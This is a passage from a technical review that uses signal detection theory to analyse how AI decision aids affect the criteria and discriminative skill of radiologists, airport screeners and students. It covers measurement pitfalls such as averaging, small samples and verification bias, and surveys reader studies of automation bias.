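d′ fell significantly for both kinds of item, while d_a did not change significantly for either. A researcher who looked only at d′ would have concluded that the liberal instruction made the screeners worse at their job. Eye tracking gave no sign of this: the share of prohibited items they looked at was about the same under both instructions. They also took longer under the liberal instruction (11.2 seconds instead of 6.8 for harmless bags that they judged correctly), which should have improved their discrimination if it had any effect.

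Leaving out a third of the screeners could have biased the result, and the first experiment was too small to estimate the slope precisely. Sterchi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 124 screeners rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Such ratings give several points on the ROC curve without a change in instructions. Counting only the most confident yes answers as yes gives the point for a very strict criterion, and including progressively less confident answers gives the points for more liberal criteria. The average slope was 0.54, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.60.

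A likely reason for a slope below 1 is that prohibited items vary more than harmless bags in how suspicious they look, because some are obvious and others are hard to recognise. Tumours vary in this way too, but Sterchi and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply to medical images. The slope probably also approaches 1 as skill falls, and one earlier baggage study implied a slope above 1. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d_a with slopes of 0.5 and 1 to see whether the conclusion depends on the slope.

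In the elbow trauma study, for example, d′ fell from 2.03 to 1.99 when the radiologists used the second AI model. With a slope of 0.5, however, d_a rises from 1.89 to 1.91, so the direction of this small change depends on the assumed slope. With the first model, the hit rate rose while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, so discrimination improved whatever the slope.

### Averaging readers with different thresholds

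Studies often report one average hit rate and one average false-alarm rate for a group of experts. If the experts have different criteria, a d′ calculated from these averages is too low.

If two radiologists both have a d′ of 1.68, but one has a criterion of −0.84 and the other +0.84, their hit rates are 0.95 and 0.50 and their false-alarm rates are 0.50 and 0.05. Averaging these rates gives 0.73 and 0.27, which imply a d′ of only 1.21, lower than either radiologist's. The estimate is too low because their two points lie on the same ROC curve, which bulges upwards, so the midpoint of a straight line between them falls below the curve. Feng and colleagues show that this happens whenever experts have different thresholds on a shared concave curve. It follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions.

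This can produce a false gain in skill. Suppose an AI system moves both radiologists to a neutral criterion. The d′ calculated from their average rates rises from 1.21 to 1.68, although neither has become better at telling images apart. The simplest precaution is to calculate d′ for each expert and then average the results.

The error also affects comparisons between experts and machines. Researchers commonly plot the average doctor as a single point and conclude that the machine is better if that point lies below the machine's ROC curve. Feng and colleagues warn that each doctor could be on the machine's curve and that the doctors could differ only in their thresholds. A deferral model that relied on the average point would keep cases for the machine that some of the doctors could have judged just as well.

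The same can happen to one expert whose threshold varies. If she is liberal in the morning and conservative in the afternoon for reasons unrelated to the cases, her pooled d′ will be lower than her d′ at either time. A contingent criterion can instead raise pooled d′.

### Hit rates of 1 and false-alarm rates of 0

An expert who finds every positive case in a test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Researchers have to adjust such rates before they can calculate criterion or skill. Kostopoulou and colleagues added 0.5 to each GP's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (2026), Mohan, Switzer and colleagues replaced rates of 0 with 1/(2N) and rates of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is a number of cases.

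Both corrections make the estimates depend on how many cases the expert judged. If an expert finds every cancer, the second rule changes the hit rate from 1 to 0.975 when there are 20 cancers and to 0.995 when there are 100. With a false-alarm rate of 0.20 in both tests, d′ is 2.80 in the first and 3.42 in the second. A hospital that ran a small test before introducing the AI and a large one afterward could mistake this difference for an improvement.

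The estimate also depends on which cases N counts. Mohan and colleagues define N as the total number of cases each doctor evaluated. If a doctor saw 588 injured patients, nine of them severely injured, and transferred none of the nine to a trauma centre, her corrected hit rate would be about 0.06 with an N of 9 and 0.0009 with an N of 588. When positive cases are rare, the choice of N can affect the estimate more than the doctor's decisions do.

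### Sampling error

Even without extreme rates, small samples make d′ and c imprecise. The variance of z(H) is approximately

H(1 − H)/(nφ²)

where n is the number of positive cases and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z(H). The variance of z(F) has the same form, with F in place of H and the number of negative cases as n. If the cases are independent, the variance of d′ is the sum of these two variances, and the variance of c is a quarter of that sum.

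With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.29 for d′ and 0.14 for c. The 95% interval for the radiologist's d′ runs from about 1.1 to 2.2. If she judged another 50 of each after the AI arrived, neither of the two possible changes (d′ rising to 2.35, or c falling to −0.33) could be clearly distinguished from no change, because each is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference. She would need roughly 160 positive and 160 negative cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting either change. At the Australian incidence of breast cancer, it would take about 140,000 unselected mammograms to collect 160 cancers.

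Researchers therefore use test sets with many more positive cases than usual. But high prevalence is a reason to adopt a more liberal criterion, so experts may not use the same criterion in a test as they do at work. Mohan and colleagues had emergency doctors decide which injured patients to transfer in an online simulation, and compared the results with the same doctors' hospital records. Half of the injured patients in the simulation were severely injured. The doctors transferred 37% of the simulated patients with minor injuries. In practice, they saw a median of 579 patients with minor injuries a year and transferred 15.

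Doctors' criteria in the simulation were not significantly correlated with their criteria in practice (0.22, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.51). Their skill in the simulation was correlated with their skill in practice (0.46) only among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year. The comparison included only 38 doctors, and Mohan and colleagues also suspect that the simulation was too simplified. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an expert's criterion in a test applies in her daily work.

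The hospital records also show how rare positives limit precision. The median doctor saw nine severely injured patients a year and transferred two of them. With one year's data, the standard error of that doctor's d′ would be about 0.48. Almost all of that error comes from the small number of severe cases, so adding more patients with minor injuries to the existing 579 would hardly reduce it.

Because positives are rare, the errors in the two estimates are also correlated, at about −0.9 for the median doctor. If a doctor happens to miss two more of the nine patients than usual, her estimated d′ falls and her estimated c rises. An unlucky year would therefore make her seem to have lost skill and become more conservative.

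Separating flagged from unflagged cases leaves even fewer positive cases for each estimate. Among 50 positive cases, an aid with a hit rate of 0.90 leaves only five unflagged. If the radiologist shifts her criterion optimally, the standard error of her conditional d′ on unflagged cases is roughly 0.75, and even that figure is only a rough approximation with so few cases.

### Missing cases and missing answers

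Researchers can choose the cases in a study and find out the right answers. They usually cannot do this with a deferral system in use, because the expert sees only the cases the system sends her, and these may be harder than the rest. Suppose half of the mammograms are easy, and the radiologist's d′ is 2.60 on those and 1.03 on the other half. Across all images, her hit and false-alarm rates are 0.80 and 0.20, which give a d′ of 1.68. If the system starts handling the easy half itself, her measured d′ drops to 1.03, although her ability has not changed.

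Selection can also create an apparent change in criterion. Suppose the system defers suspicious-looking images to her. The healthy images in this group will look more like cancer than most healthy images do, so she will raise more false alarms even with the same threshold. If the selection raises the average evidence by 0.5 standard deviations for healthy images and by 0.2 for cancers, her d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.38 and her c from 0 to −0.35. A designer who compared these numbers with the old ones would think she had become less skilled and more liberal.

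The second problem is that hospitals often learn whether a patient has cancer only after a positive reading, because women with suspicious mammograms have biopsies and the others go home. Suppose the radiologist reads 1,000 images, including 100 cancers, and calls 260 positive (80 cancers and 180 healthy women). Biopsies settle all 260 cases. The hospital later learns the truth about a random tenth of the 740 women she cleared, and finds two missed cancers and 72 healthy women. The estimates of her criterion and skill depend heavily on how the analyst treats the other 666 women, whose true status is unknown.

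| Method | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth known for all 1,000 women | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Leave out women with unknown status | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.40 | −1.27 |
| Count women with unknown status as healthy | 0.98 | 0.20 | 2.83 | −0.56 |

Leaving these women out makes the radiologist look extremely liberal, because the data then lack most of her negative answers. Counting them as healthy makes her look far more skilled than she is, because 18 of her 20 misses are scored as correct.

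In the first of these situations, a different measure of skill avoids part of the error. Mohan and colleagues calculate d′ from odds instead of from the bell curve, as ln[H/(1 − H)] − ln[F/(1 − F)]. On this scale, the radiologist's true d′ is 2.77. Losing nine tenths of her negative answers multiplies the odds of a yes by ten for both cancers and healthy women, so d′ stays at 2.77 and only the criterion is distorted. This works only if the chance of learning the truth depends only on her answer. But a woman with a missed cancer is more likely than a healthy woman to come back, because she develops symptoms.

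Random audits can deal with both problems. The system sends the expert a random share of the cases it would normally keep, and the hospital establishes the truth for a random share of her negative answers, through long-term follow-up or a panel of other readers. The analyst then weights each audited case by one divided by its chance of selection. In the example, each of the 74 women counts ten times, so the two missed cancers become 20 and the 72 healthy women become 720, which recovers the true rates.

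Weighting removes the bias but not the sampling error. Another random tenth could easily contain zero or four missed cancers, which would make the estimated hit rate 1.00 or 0.67. Designers can improve precision by auditing doubtful images more often, as long as every image has a known, nonzero chance of selection. To measure the expert's unaided skill, they also need to hide the AI's advice in a random part of the audit. Otherwise, they can only measure how she performs with the advice.

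### Hierarchical models

With few cases per expert, calculating d′ separately for each gives noisy results, and pooling everyone's answers brings back the averaging problem. Hierarchical signal detection models offer a compromise. They assume that the experts' values of d′ and c come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimate that distribution and the individual values together. In a simplified version with a known standard error,

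estimate = w × (own d′) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true skill across experts and SE is the standard error of the expert's own figure. If τ is 0.30 and SE is 0.29, w is about 0.52. A radiologist who scores 2.30 in a group with an average of 1.68 then gets an estimate of 2.00. With more cases, SE shrinks and her own results count for more.

Hierarchical models can show how much experts differ in skill and criterion, and whether an AI system changes some of them more than others. They also handle perfect scores without an arbitrary correction, because the group's results keep the estimate finite. But they assume each expert resembles the others in the group. If the AI worsens one radiologist's judgment and improves her colleagues', the model will pull her estimate towards theirs, and a deferral system that uses this estimate will rely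 on her too much until she has judged enough cases. Hierarchical models also cannot recover the slope of the ROC curve from yes/no answers under a single criterion, and any bias in how the hospital selected or verified the cases will bias their estimates.

### Models that use response times

Signal detection theory does not account for how long an expert takes to answer. Evidence-accumulation models use both her answers and her response times. In the version that Strickland and colleagues applied to automated advice, each possible answer has a counter that rises at its own rate, and the first counter to reach its threshold determines the decision. The rates represent the strength of the evidence for each answer, and the thresholds represent how much evidence she requires. The models also estimate the time she needs for everything else, such as pressing a key.

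A threshold here is the amount of evidence a person needs before giving a particular answer, which is different from a criterion. If she raises the thresholds for both answers, she answers more slowly and usually more accurately, so her d′ rises even though evidence reaches her no faster. If she lowers only the threshold for yes, she says yes more often, as she would with a more liberal criterion. A radiologist's d′ could therefore be higher with AI because she takes more time, and yes/no answers alone would not reveal this.

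In the aircraft experiment, 24 participants, mostly students, made 2,400 decisions each, half of them with advice that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy was 94% when the advice was correct and 89% on matching trials without advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 73%, lower than without it. Strickland and colleagues distinguished two ways advice could have these effects. It could speed up the counter for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the counter for the other answer (inhibition). Both make people agree with the aid more often, so in yes/no data both look like a contingent criterion. Response times help separate them, since excitation makes agreement faster and inhibition makes disagreement slower.

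According to the model, the advice worked mainly through inhibition. This matters in practice because excitation alone could trigger an answer before a person had properly looked at the aircraft, whereas with inhibition she still needs evidence of her own. However, participants may have been unusually careful, because the scoring penalised them heavily for accepting wrong advice and the instructions warned them about it. A later overview, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), reports that people generally rely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, but start to use excitation when it is more reliable. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) describes the same contrast as one between an aid that advises and one that triggers the response.

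Response times can also reveal effects that do not appear in the answers. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people without medical expertise saw X-rays of possible fractures, each with advice supposedly from an AI or from other participants, and chose to agree or disagree with the advice. They agreed about as often with both sources but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice. According to the best-fitting model, they set higher thresholds for it, while evidence accumulated at the same rate. A second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists, had a similar result.

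That interpretation depends on the model's assumptions. The best-fitting version let thresholds differ between correct and incorrect advice, which participants could not tell apart before examining the image. In their guide, Strickland and colleagues assume that thresholds do not depend on the stimulus, because it would be circular for people to set them using something they have yet to work out. If this objection is right, some of what van Maanen and colleagues attribute to caution may instead reflect differences in the evidence.

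Accumulation models also need many decisions per person and were developed for quick choices. A radiologist may spend several minutes on a scan, take a phone call and then dictate a report, so the time in the hospital's log is a poor measure of how long she took to decide.

### Skill and preferences

Economists have studied the same problem by comparing doctors in ordinary practice. They traditionally assumed that doctors who make different decisions about similar patients have different preferences; for example, some may fear missing a disease more than others do. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, allow doctors to differ in skill as well. They show that data from practice can partially identify both skill and preferences, which means narrowing down the possible values without always settling on one. This mainly requires that patients reach doctors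 more or less at random, so that each doctor sees a similar mix.

The logic is easiest to see from two figures for each radiologist: the share of all her cases that she calls positive, R, and the share of all her cases that turn out to be misses, M. If π is the prevalence,

H = (π − M)/π

F = (R − π + M)/(1 − π)

Suppose one radiologist calls 26% of her cases positive and misses a cancer in 2% of her cases, while another calls 30% positive and misses a cancer in 3%. If both were on the same ROC curve, the one who called more cases positive would miss fewer cancers. The second radiologist misses more, so she must be less skilled, whatever the prevalence is.

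The exact values of d′ depend on the prevalence. If 10% of cases are positive, the first radiologist has a hit rate of 0.80, a false-alarm rate of 0.20 and a d′ of 1.68. If 5% are positive, the same records give rates of 0.60 and 0.24 and a d′ of 0.95. The method also needs an accurate count of misses, for example from patients who come back with the disease.

In this kind of model, a doctor's preferences are the relative costs they attach to misses and false alarms, not the criterion itself. The best criterion also depends on skill, so doctors with the same preferences can rightly have different criteria. If the best criterion is −0.33 at a d′ of 1.68, it is about −0.55 at a d′ of 1 with the same costs and prevalence.

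We can infer doctors' preferences from their criteria only if we assume that they choose those criteria well. The sluggish adjustment that Landy describes makes this doubtful, because a doctor who has not fully adapted to a low prevalence could seem to care more about misses than she does. Random assignment is also hard to preserve once a deferral model is in use, since the model's purpose is to send particular cases to particular decision-makers. The experts' records then remain comparable only for the cases still assigned at random.

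## What happens to experts while the AI's advice is in view

In one study, working with AI made 20 radiologists better at telling whether a pathology was present, but also more willing to report one, and their false-alarm rate rose. The 2021 study tested a commercial diagnostic system from the Australian company Harrison.ai on 1,163 cases. In *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us*, researchers later fitted hierarchical signal detection models to the radiologists' readings of 127 pathologies and found both changes whether they analysed the answers by radiologist or by pathology.

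Better discrimination lowers the false-alarm rate and a more liberal criterion raises it, so the rate goes up only if c falls by more than half the rise in d′. A drop that large may still have been right, because a reader whose skill improves should usually become more liberal when positive cases are rare. In the earlier example with one positive case in ten, the best adjustment raises the hit rate from 32% to 59% and the false-alarm rate from 1.6% to 1.7%. A much larger rise in false alarms would make sense only if misses were worse than false alarms. With 127 pathologies to check, an increase of half a percentage point on each would mean about 0.6 extra false findings per healthy patient.

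The gain appears to be in pooled d′, so the radiologists could have achieved it by using contingent criteria, without seeing more in the images. But the system also outlined areas of the image, which could have helped them notice things they would otherwise have missed.

### Airport screeners and students with the same aid

Expertise may affect whether the decision threshold or discriminative skill changes. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, asked 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained one. Half the screeners and half the students had an aid that could put a red frame around the whole bag or the suspicious object, and they could also switch it off. After the researchers excluded one student, each of the four groups had 15 people.

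| Group | d′ | c | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the aid | 2.29 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Students without the aid | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The hit and false-alarm rates in the table follow from the average d′ and c. Both groups were more liberal with the aid, but only the students discriminated significantly better. (The article's discussion describes the change in criterion the other way round, as fewer "target" answers, which contradicts its own figures.)

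With 15 people per group, the difference between students and screeners is uncertain. The 95% interval for the screeners' change in d′ runs from about −0.2 to 0.3, so they may have gained a little. The test of whether students gained more than screeners fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

An unchanged pooled d′ also doesn't show that the screeners' own discrimination stayed the same. The aid flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but it was right only 75% of the time. Its errors were flagging harmless bags and framing the wrong object in bags that contained a weapon. If these two errors were equally common, the aid flagged a quarter of the harmless bags. A screener who judged flagged bags as usual and cleared all the others would then have had a pooled d′ of about 2.9. The screeners reached only 2.33, so they either made poor use of the aid or discriminated less well while using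 it. Poor use would be understandable, because the instructions said only that the system might sometimes fail. Three of the 15 screeners never switched the aid on.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's probability

A probability gives the expert more information than a flag does, but she has to decide how much weight to give it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

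The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their own probabilities towards the AI's, but its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They did better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer and worsened the performance of those who were confident. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

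Agarwal and colleagues attribute these results to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, as the students in the coloured-dot experiments did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that a shadow on the image leads a radiologist to put the probability at 60%. The AI also gives 60%. If its prediction were independent evidence, she should multiply the two odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and arrive at 69%. But if the prediction is based only on the same shadow, the right answer is still 60%. If she calls a patient positive only when the probability exceeds 65%, counting the shadow twice will lead her to call this patient positive when she should not.

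A radiologist who only underweights the AI's advice still benefits from it, because she adjusts her assessment in the right direction, though by too little. One who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own can do worse with the AI than without it on some cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

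The radiologists in the Harrison.ai study discriminated better with AI, while those in this experiment did not improve on average. One possible reason is that the Harrison.ai system marked areas of the image, whereas this AI gave only probabilities. But the studies also differed in their cases, readers and measures of performance.

### Cases that the AI gets wrong

Averages over all cases don't show what happens when the AI is wrong. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had flagged.

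The readers' median hit rate on the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, as one would expect if the absence of a mark reassured them. But their false-alarm rate on the cases the AI wrongly flagged also fell, from 79% to 61%, although a mark should have made them more suspicious.

In an experiment with chest X-rays, researchers made up the results of a supposed AI, including its errors. Five radiologists decided which of 90 patients needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer, first without AI and then in three sessions with it. (The researchers excluded a sixth, who had not fully believed the cover story.) The supposed AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal", and was wrong about four cancers and eight healthy patients. The radiologists believed that its results would be kept in the patients' files in two of the AI sessions, but not in the other. In one of the two sessions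 where they believed the results would be kept, a box also marked the suspicious area on images labelled "abnormal".

The table shows results only for the cases the AI got wrong. The d′ and c values are calculated from the reported rates.

| Condition | H, cancers the AI missed | F, healthy cases it flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, no AI | 0.71 | 0.79 | −0.25 | −0.68 |
| Mammograms, AI | 0.39 | 0.61 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
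| Chest, no AI | 0.97 | 0.51 | 1.89 | −0.98 |
| Chest, AI result kept | 0.67 | 0.86 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| Chest, AI result not kept | 0.73 | 0.81 | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Chest, AI result kept, box shown | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.04 | −0.84 |

A shift in threshold alone would lower this d′, because the hit rates come from cases without a flag and the false-alarm rates from cases with one. The fall is therefore not evidence of a collapse in skill, even in the chest experiment, where it looks most like one. The radiologist with a constant d′ of 1.68 and the best criteria for her aid finds 32% of the cancers it misses and calls positive 68% of the healthy images it flags. On those cases taken together, her d′ would be −0.94. The same shift produces a misleading gain in pooled d′, where most of the aid's answers are right.

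A threshold account fits the chest experiment fairly well. The radiologists' threshold for calling an image abnormal would have to rise by 1.49 units when the AI's result was "normal" and fall by 1.05 units when it was "abnormal". They also raised fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's result would not be kept in the file (80.5% instead of 86.0%, p = 0.03). The images and the AI's results were the same, so this difference probably reflects how willing the radiologists were to contradict the AI on the record, not what they could see.

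The effect of the box is harder to interpret. Misses on the cancers labelled "normal" fell from 33% to 21% in the session with boxes, although those images had no box. The radiologists may have had more attention for those images because the boxes made the others quicker to search. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen every image three times. Each percentage is based on 20 judgments, from five radiologists reading four such cancers.

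A threshold shift toward the AI's answer cannot explain the mammography results, because readers made fewer false alarms on the cases the AI had flagged. A generally stricter criterion in the second round would lower both rates, and since every reader worked without AI first, that round could have differed for reasons unrelated to the AI. Another possible explanation is that a reader who is worried about a region may feel reassured if the AI gives it a suspicion score of only 10 or 35 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall without AI, but only two did with AI.

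Without the AI's advice, the readers had a false-alarm rate of 79% on these cases, so the images that misled the AI usually misled them too. Meyer and Kuchar's estimates assume that such errors are independent, which was not true here.

### Does a missing mark make readers search less?

A reader can miss a cancer because she never looks at it or because she looks at it and doesn't consider it suspicious enough. If she searches less because there is no mark, she has less evidence to judge and her conditional d′ falls. If she only demands more evidence, her conditional d′ stays the same.

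Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On healthy cases the AI wrongly flagged, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 seconds without it. Fixation behaviour did not change on cases where the AI was right. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' interpretation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected cancers.

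These results weakly support the idea that people gather less evidence. The changes are about 6% and 4%, while the hit rate on missed cancers fell by almost half. Fixations per second also don't show whether a reader looked at the tumour. And the causation could be reversed, since a reader who has decided that an image is healthy has less reason to keep examining it.

The false-alarm rate on healthy images without marks would help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose readers' false-alarm rate on these images is 20% without AI. If their skill stayed constant and only a stricter threshold lowered their hit rate from 71% to 39%, the false-alarm rate should fall to about 5%. If they missed cancers because they had gathered worse evidence, the false-alarm rate might not fall. The test set contained only six such images, too few to represent healthy mammograms in general. Taib and colleagues'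 readers also had little experience with the AI, and all of them used the same vendor's system.

AI can also direct radiologists' attention to lesions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without AI while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The set included mammograms from 150 women, according to MedImaging's *AI helps radiologists spot more lesions in mammograms*. With AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at lesions and their accuracy improved, but their average hit rate, specificity and reading time did not change. Accuracy can improve while hit rate and specificity stay the same if "accuracy" means the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how well a reader ranks all the images by suspicion and not only on which ones she calls positive.

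The two eye-tracking studies are compatible. A mark that draws attention to a lesion can improve discrimination on that image, while a reader who relies on marks may search less well where one is missing. Conditional d′ would then rise or fall depending on the AI's output, and an average over all cases could hide both effects.

### Differences between readers

Radiologists already differ considerably before they use AI. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, analysed more than three million screening examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. Within each country, radiologists with higher hit rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, as one would expect if they differed in their criteria. The average rates of individual readers give the following values of d′ and c:

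| Country | Readers | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 33 | 0.630 | 0.035 | 2.14 | 0.74 |
| England | 206 | 0.782 | 0.041 | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| Norway | 120 | 0.702 | 0.051 | 2.17 | 0.55 |

The table roughly indicates the criteria that readers start from, but it does not rank the countries' radiologists, because the countries also differ in screening interval and length of follow-up. The starting criterion affects how an AI changes a reader's results. Suppose two readers both have a d′ of 2.14, one with a criterion of 0.74 and the other with 0.20, and an AI makes both more liberal by 0.30. The first reader's hit rate rises by 11 percentage points and false-alarm rate by 3. The second reader's hit rate rises by 7 points and false-alarm rate by 6. The AI would seem to help the first reader much more, although it shifted both criteria by the same amount.

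The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also differed in how they responded to the same AI. In an analysis of 140 of them, AI assistance raised hit rates by between 1.9 and 11.8 percentage points. Its effect on specificity ranged from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 3.1, so some radiologists raised more false alarms with AI and others raised fewer. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

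In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) examined whether two other traits, both measured without AI, predicted how much each of the 227 radiologists gained from it. The first was accuracy, and the second was how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Martin calls the second trait "calibration", which is different from recalibrating a deferral model. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with equally realistic confidence, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation more realistic gained 0.49 points more.

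If a radiologist happens to do badly on some cases without AI, she will look less able and will also seem to improve more when she reads with AI, even if the AI doesn't help her. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Martin measured the two traits for each case using only the radiologist's other cases.

The associations are small and somewhat fragile. Individual results had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. Neither association was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the association with realistic confidence also lost significance when Martin measured realistic confidence in another common way.

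Accuracy depends on the decision criterion as well as on discriminative skill. If one finding in ten is truly present, a radiologist with a d′ of 1.68 can raise her accuracy from 80% to 92% by moving her criterion from 0 to 1.31. So the less accurate radiologists might have gained more because the AI corrected a poor criterion rather than compensated for poor discrimination. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for each radiologist could distinguish these explanations.

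AI might also make radiologists more alike. In an exploratory analysis of the Harrison.ai study, their "disease coverage rates" became more uniform when they used AI. If this means their thresholds moved closer together, averaging their rates would produce the false gain in skill described earlier. The hierarchical models avoid this by estimating d′ for each radiologist.

### Experiments with non-experts

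Laboratory experiments with non-experts can vary the AI's advice over many more cases than radiologists have time to judge. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained students to look for cancers that she had inserted into images of healthy breasts. The experiment tested computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas with a red box. In each condition, the students judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of these 100, 60 had a box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. Of the 900 images without a cancer, 225 had a box.

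The students' criterion was most conservative on cancers without a box, less conservative when the box was in the wrong place, and most liberal when it was in the right place. Their d′ was highest when the box was in the right place and lowest when it was in the wrong place. These effects were large and statistically clear in the 19 students Kunar analysed.

The difference in criterion is reasonable. An image with a box had a 26% chance of containing a cancer, and one without a box had a 3% chance, so a student should have needed much less evidence to say yes when there was a box. The differences in d′ are harder to interpret, because a student did not know whether a box was in the right place before she examined the image. Separating the cancers by whether the box was correct therefore measures how much a correctly placed box helps and how much a misplaced one distracts, rather than conditional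 d′.

Kunar also compared boxes that appeared automatically with boxes that students could request after giving a first answer. Students requested the boxes in only 34% of trials. The article reports a more conservative criterion with automatic boxes, but the error rates suggest the opposite. With automatic boxes, students missed 26% of cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 30%, compared with 32% and 17% when the boxes were optional. These rates give a c of −0.06 with automatic boxes and 0.24 with optional ones, so the reported effect on the criterion is doubtful.

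In a second experiment with 20 participants, students always gave a first answer before seeing the AI's marks, then answered again. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic boxes, especially when the box was wrong, and did not raise more false alarms. Searching the image independently may have kept them from relying too much on the AI. But they also looked at every image twice, which could have helped even without the marks.

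*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested whether a box misleads people only by drawing their eyes to the wrong place. It replaced the box with a written message such as "Cancer Present", which was correct in 67% of cases. In four experiments with 36 to 39 students each, students still missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the AI was wrong. The message did not point to any location, so misdirected attention to a spot cannot be the only cause. Students missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only when the AI flagged a possible cancer.

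Warnings about the AI's errors can help, but their effect depends on how common cancers are. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that giving students a mild warning made no difference. When half of the images contained a target, a strong warning reduced both the false alarms and the misses caused by wrong marks. When only a tenth did, it reduced the false alarms but not the misses. The students still benefited from correct marks in both cases.

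These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead people even without professional pressure to agree with it, but the size of the effect may differ for experts. The students had minutes of training, and Kunar used only four different cancers. In the airport study, the same aid changed the students' d′ much more than the screeners'.

### Changes in criterion and skill by study

In the table below, a negative change in c means people became more liberal. The figures for the elbow, mammography and chest X-ray studies are calculated from hit and false-alarm rates. "AI errors only" means the hits come from cancers the AI missed and the false alarms from healthy cases it flagged, so the change in d′ is neither pooled nor conditional. A dash means the performance measure does not separate out the criterion.

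| Study | Who took part | Change in c | Change in d′ | Pooled or conditional d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* | 20 radiologists | More liberal | Higher | Pooled |
| *Elbow trauma in children*, model 1 | 8 radiologists | −0.13 | +0.26 | Pooled |
| *Elbow trauma in children*, model 2 | 8 radiologists | −0.10 | −0.04 | Pooled |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 30 airport screeners | −0.26 | +0.04 | Pooled |
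| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | – | No average gain in diagnostic quality | Pooled |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 mammogram readers | +0.68 | −0.31 | AI errors only |
| Chest X-rays with planted errors, AI result kept, no box | 5 radiologists | +0.22 | −2.53 | AI errors only |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 30 students (non-experts) | −0.33 | +0.34 | Pooled |
| Kunar, first experiment | 19 students (non-experts) | More liberal with a box than without one | Highest with a correct box, lowest with a misplaced one | Separated by whether the box was correct |

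## What changes after prolonged use, and when the AI is taken away

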